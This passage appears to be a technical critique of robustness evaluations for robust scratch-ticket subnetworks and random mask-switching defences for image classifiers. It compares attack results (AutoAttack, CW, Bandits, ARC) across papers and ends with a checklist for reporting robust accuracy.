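|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
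| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

As one would hope, the three gradient-based attacks agree in the first row, and the attack without gradients is weaker because it has less information. In the second row, the cross-entropy attack fails almost completely, even with an automatic step size. In the third row, FAB never succeeds and Square Attack beats every gradient-based attack, a clear sign that the gradients are misleading. The third defence's published robust accuracy was 52.4%.

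### Other attacks on robust scratch tickets

Fu and colleagues ran AutoAttack with its default settings and added several other attacks. CW-Inf and CW-L2 directly reduce the correct class's lead. CW-Inf limits the change to each pixel, while CW-L2 keeps the perturbation's overall length small. Bandits estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so it doesn't need access to them. The limit in the table is 8/255, except for CW-L2, which has none.

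| Network | AutoAttack | CW-Inf | CW-L2 | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 46.39% | 48.99% | 52.78% | 66.99% |
| ResNet18, 5% kept | 45.75% | 48.07% | 51.74% | 61.18% |
| ResNet18, 20% kept | 42.55% | 45.03% | 49.35% | 65.47% |
| WideResNet32, adversarially trained | 49.66% | 54.16% | 57.13% | 69.28% |
| WideResNet32, 5% kept | 48.90% | 51.53% | 55.58% | 66.04% |

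The 5% subnetwork of WideResNet32 leads the trained ResNet18 by about as much under CW-Inf (2.54 points) as under AutoAttack (2.51). The paper's text gives the CW-Inf lead as 2.80 points, but that is the lead under CW-L2.

Bandits is at least 15 points weaker than AutoAttack on every network, so there is no sign that the gradients of these subnetworks are misleading. Separate results for Square Attack would give better evidence, since Croce and Hein describe it as more successful than other gradient-free attacks. Under Bandits, the 5% subnetwork of ResNet18 also looks much worse than the 20% one, while under AutoAttack the order is reversed. A weak attack leaves most correct classifications unchanged, so its results depend heavily on natural accuracy, which tends to be lower in very sparse subnetworks.

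The CW-L2 figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. With no limit on the length of the perturbation, an attacker can turn any image into one of another class, so a perfect attack would reduce every network's accuracy to 0%. The attack in these tests left some images correctly classified because it used one fixed weight to balance causing a wrong answer against keeping the perturbation short. The images that survived were those that needed too long a perturbation to justify a wrong answer at that weight.

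Fu and colleagues also used a form of PGD that limits the perturbation's length. At a length of 0.5, the 5% subnetwork of WideResNet32 and the trained dense network scored about two points apart, but at a length of 2.00 the subnetwork scored 45.96% and the dense network 34.66%. They suggest that the subnetworks overfit less to the type of perturbation used in training.

Geometry shows that this attack missed some adversarial examples. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 7.87/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.71, so a length limit of 1.71 permits almost every perturbation that a limit of 8/255 per pixel permits, and many more. Robust accuracy should therefore be lower at 1.71 than at 8/255, or about the same. But for the 20% subnetwork of ResNet18, it was 44.35% at 1.71 and 42.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 11-point lead over the dense WideResNet32 may be real, but only a stronger length-limited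 attack could confirm it.

### The small fall from 8/255 to 12/255

When the perturbation limit rises from 8/255 to 12/255, the trained ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack falls only 5.3 points, from 46.39% to 41.13%. It had lost 35 points between no attack and 8/255, so the average loss per 1/255 drops from 4.4 points to 1.3. Such an abrupt change is surprising, although losses can slow down once only the most robust images remain. For comparison, Croce and Hein found that the robust accuracy of JEM-0, a different kind of classifier that was not adversarially trained, fell from 42.55% at 4/255 to 6.36% at 8/255.

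The fall is small for the subnetworks too, and also under CW-Inf and Bandits, so the cause is unlikely to be a property of random weights. The fall may be small because the results at 12/255 come from different networks. Fu and colleagues evidently trained a separate dense network for each perturbation limit on ImageNet, because the dense network's natural accuracy changes from 56.25% to 50.41% when the limit doubles. If they did the same on CIFAR-10, the networks tested at 12/255 were trained on stronger perturbations, and a small fall would be less surprising. Otherwise, the small fall would be a reason to suspect the attack.

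Accuracy falls least for the 10% subnetwork of WideResNet32, from 43.91% at 8/255 to 43.67% at 12/255. The 8/255 figure already looked like an error. The 12/255 figure is in line with its neighbours' results, which fell by three to six points between the two settings, so about 47% to 50% is more plausible at 8/255.

Testing one fixed network at many perturbation limits would settle both questions. Robust accuracy should fall steadily as the limit rises, and at 128/255 it should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

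### Comparing results from different papers

Fu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 51.39% for an RST, and Liu and colleagues report 34.95%. The two experiments differ too much for this gap to show a failed replication. Fu and colleagues tested 10% of WideResNet32 under PGD-20 after 160 epochs of search. Liu and colleagues tested 1% of ResNet-34 under AutoAttack, apparently after 100 epochs.

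Some of Liu and colleagues' ablation experiments allow a fairer comparison because they used the same remaining ratios as the RSTs and also kept the same share of weights in every layer. All figures below are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Weights kept | Fu and colleagues, ResNet18 | Liu and colleagues, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.19% | 42.85% |
| 20% | 42.55% | 43.23% |
| 10% | 45.30% | 42.13% |
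| 5% | 45.75% | 41.12% |

The results now agree to within five points, and to within one at the two higher ratios. This is not an exact replication, because the networks, initial weights and search lengths still differ and the ResNet-34 has a last normalisation layer. But the agreement suggests that the ResNet18 results are roughly the right size, and that Piras and colleagues got much lower figures after 20 epochs because of their settings.

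Methods compared in the same paper can also be trained for different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues ran their own search for 400 epochs on CIFAR but list 100 for the RST baseline, whose developers used 160. Their ablations show roughly how much this mattered. In the next table, each row changes the search in the row above it, and every search keeps 1% of ResNet-34.

| Search | Robust accuracy |
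|---|---|
| RST baseline | 34.95% |
| Their own implementation of nearly the same search, 400 epochs | 36.88% |
| With the last normalisation layer | 39.32% |
| With more weights kept in small layers ($p=0.1$) | 45.01% |
| With ±1 weights | 45.06% |

About two points of the ten-point gap are between the baseline and the longer version of nearly the same search, and other differences in the code may account for some of those two points. On ImageNet100, where both methods trained for 100 epochs, the RST still scored only 17.54%, against 33.04% for the newer method. The unequal training therefore explains only part of the newer method's advantage on CIFAR-10.

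### Attacks made for a different network

An adversarial image made for one network may also fool another, which is called transfer. Fu and colleagues tested transfer between several versions of ResNet18, using PGD-20 to make the images. Each row of the table shows the network the images were made for, and each column shows the network tested on them.

| Images made for | 5% subnetwork | 20% subnetwork | Naturally trained | Adversarially trained |
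|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained dense network | 74.35% | 79.22% | 0% | 81.28% |
| Adversarially trained dense network | 62.01% | 66.78% | 81.96% | 50.19% |
| Subnetwork of the same ratio, other random seed | 64.78% | 68.22% | – | – |

Each seed needs its own attack, because reusing adversarial images from an earlier run would make the second subnetwork look about 20 points more robust than it is.

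Attacks also transfer poorly between masks of one random network. In *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that ResNet18 subnetworks scored between 45.1% and 47.3% on adversarial images made to attack them. They scored between 65.5% and 69.9% on images made to attack a ResNet18 mask with a different remaining ratio. That range is about the same as for different seeds, so sharing the random weights does not seem to help the attacker much.

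However, resistance to transferred attacks is not evidence of robustness. The naturally trained network in the table correctly classifies 81.96% of the images made to attack the adversarially trained network, but its accuracy falls to 0% under an attack made for it.

### Switching masks at random

Fu and colleagues used this poor transfer as the basis for a defence called R2S (random RST switch). The device stores six masks for one random network, with remaining ratios from 5% to 30%, and picks one at random for each prediction. In the basic test, the attacker also picks a mask at random and makes an adversarial image for it. Against PGD-20, the switching ResNet18 scored 63.93%, compared with 50.19% for the adversarially trained network.

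Simple averaging explains this figure. The attacker picks the right mask one time in six, when accuracy is about 46%, and a wrong one five times in six, when it is about 68%, so the average is about 64%. Adding masks lowers the chance of a match, which raises the score without making any mask more robust. The score was 61.03% with four masks and 64.02% with seven. Masks from an adversarially trained network gave similar results, so the effect does not depend on random weights.

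An attacker who knows all six masks can target them together instead of guessing which one to attack. Fu and colleagues tried two such attacks. One follows the average gradient of all the masks, and the other attacks their averaged prediction.

| Attack on the switching ResNet18 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 on one random mask | 63.93% |
| PGD-20 on the averaged prediction | 59.05% |
| PGD-20 with averaged gradients | 57.59% |
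| CW-Inf | 54.02% |
| AutoAttack | 51.92% |

Which of the two averaging attacks is stronger varies. Attacking the averaged prediction did more damage on WideResNet32, and on CIFAR-100 with both networks. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also describes averaging the softmax probabilities as a stronger variant of the attack that averages the loss.

An attack that follows the average gradient can fail even when a successful attack is easy. Suppose one classifier uses only $x_1$, another uses only $x_2$, and each is correct when its value is positive. The input is $(0.8, 0.8)$, and the perturbation can have length at most 1. Lowering $x_1$ by 1 makes the first classifier wrong, so a random choice between the two is wrong half the time. Following the average gradient instead lowers both values by 0.71, to 0.09, and both classifiers stay correct.

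In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved that attacks on the average loss can miss adversarial examples in this way. Their attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, computes a change that should fool each one, and keeps the change only if the average accuracy does not rise. They tested it on an earlier defence that switched at random between two ResNet-18s. The pair's accuracy was 61.61% under the averaging attack and 47.43% under ARC, below the 51.73% of a single adversarially trained network under PGD. They also switched at random between three networks trained with DVERGE. Each network withstood about 87% of the adversarial images made for the others, but the accuracy of the three together fell from 43.36% under the averaging attack to 14.88% under ARC.

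Random switching between scratch tickets should not collapse like this, because every mask is fairly robust by itself. Let $a_i$ be 1 if mask $i$ classifies the perturbed image correctly and 0 if not. Then, for $M$ masks,

$$\min_\delta\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M a_i(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\min_\delta\, a_i(x+\delta).$$

The left side uses a single perturbation against all the masks, while the right side uses the worst perturbation for each mask, so switching is never less robust than its masks are on average. Four of the six masks have published AutoAttack results, which average 44.7%. If the other two are similar and AutoAttack found nearly all adversarial examples, the true figure for switching is at least about 45%. The trained dense network scores 46.39%, so the advantage of switching could be several points or nothing.

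Every valid attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest result is closest to the truth. Of the published figures, 51.92% is therefore the one to quote, since 63.93% mainly measures how often the attacker guessed wrong. But the attack also has to suit the defence. Croce and Hein adapt AutoAttack to randomised networks by averaging each gradient over 20 passes, accepting a change in Square Attack only if it helps on average over 20 passes, and leaving out FAB. They then average the results over five runs. In all nine of their tests on randomised defences, this version gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one, in one case 26.3% instead of 52.8%. Fu and colleagues instead describe AutoAttack with its default settings and an attacker who uses one random mask.

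The result does not quite fit that description. For the overall figure to be 51.92%, accuracy would have to be about 53% when the masks differ, compared with about 68% under PGD-20. AutoAttack is the stronger attack on a single mask, but there is no obvious reason for it to transfer so much better. FAB's images in particular lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different classifier would often classify them correctly. Perhaps AutoAttack ran on the switching network itself and counted an attack as successful after one wrong prediction. This would make the defence look worse than it is, because the next prediction might use a mask that classifies the image correctly. In that case, 57.59% would be the lowest reliable upper bound. Running ARC on the six masks and scoring the result by averaging over all of them would narrow the range.

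Peng and colleagues extended the idea to 40 subnetworks of four architectures, combining a random selection for each prediction. They report 67.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they tested the combination only against attacks that use averaged gradients. ARC lowered such results by 14 points or more in similar defences, so the 67.72% figure should also be tested with ARC.

### A checklist for robustness results

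- Give the attack, the limit and the norm with every robust accuracy, along with the natural accuracy.
- Report AutoAttack's four parts separately. Be suspicious if Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks, or if the cross-entropy attack is far weaker than the others.
- Test the same network at several limits, up to one at which it can only guess.
- Make new adversarial images for every mask and every seed.
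- For a randomised defence, use attacks that take all the masks into account, including one that handles them one at a time, and average the accuracy over the random choices.
- Compare methods at the same architecture, remaining ratio and search length, or state the differences.
- Quote the lowest result from a valid attack, even if another attack is more common in the literature.
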